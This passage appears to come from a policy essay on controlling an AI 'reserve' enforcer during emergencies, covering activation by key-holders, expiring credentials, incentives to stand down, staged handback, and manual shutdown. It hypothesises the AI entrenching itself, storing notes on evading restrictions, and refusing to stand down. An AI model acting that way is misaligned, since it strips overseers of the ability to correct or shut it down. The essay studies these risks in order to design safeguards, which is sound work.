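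These arrangements work best together. For example, two of three key-holders could activate the reserve for 72 hours, and an outside body would have to approve any extension. This would keep the first response fast and prevent a small group from running the reserve indefinitely. The key-holders should also have no power to change the reserve's training or choose its targets, since someone who held those powers as well could use the reserve as a political weapon.

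### Returning the reserve to standby

Once the reserve has taken over, the country depends on it as it depended on the enforcer. In the earlier invented example, the reserve provides protection worth 60 and costs 15 to run, so if no replacement were ready, officials would tolerate up to 45 of misconduct before they preferred no enforcement at all. The reserve's operators could make themselves harder to replace just by doing the job for a year, while the old enforcer's staff left and its permissions lapsed.

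Officials should therefore start preparing another reserve as soon as they activate the first one. If the old enforcer only broke down, it may be the best candidate once repaired. If it misbehaved, they need something else, and for a while they might have to rely on a human team that can disconnect the new enforcer's data centres.

A time limit helps if the reserve can't extend it. For example, the reserve's credentials could expire after 30 days unless the key-holders renewed them through a system it can't access. But if the credentials expired during an attack, enforcement would stop. A safer rule is to let new powers, such as permission to delete files on private computers, expire first and to keep basic monitoring running until a successor is in place.

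The way the reserve's supplier is paid can encourage it to stand down. A company that earns 6 a year for waiting and 21 for working loses 15 a year when the emergency ends, so it may keep finding reasons to continue. The government could pay only the extra costs of active duty, plus a bonus for a prompt handover. Human team members may also need a promise of other work.

The return itself is risky. Albrecht found that coup plotters tended to strike either just after power had changed hands or when a ruler had stayed too long. Officials could hand back one sector or region at a time, with both systems monitoring during each step, and stop if protection got worse. Before handing back most of the country, they would learn whether the reserve really gave up its access.

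An AI reserve that has been on duty differs from the system officials tested before the emergency. It may have read months of hostile messages, stored notes about how to avoid restrictions or received hurried updates. Staff can restore the version they saved before activation, which no government can do with a militia, but they should keep the later version offline for investigation. Clymer and colleagues suggest preserving an AI adviser's weights and memory so that people can judge its decisions in hindsight and reward it accordingly. A reserve that expected such a review would have some reason to stand down honestly.

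If the reserve refuses an order to stand down, the key-holders would need staff who can cut its power and network connections by hand. Those staff would need to have practised this and to work for neither the reserve's supplier nor the former enforcer.
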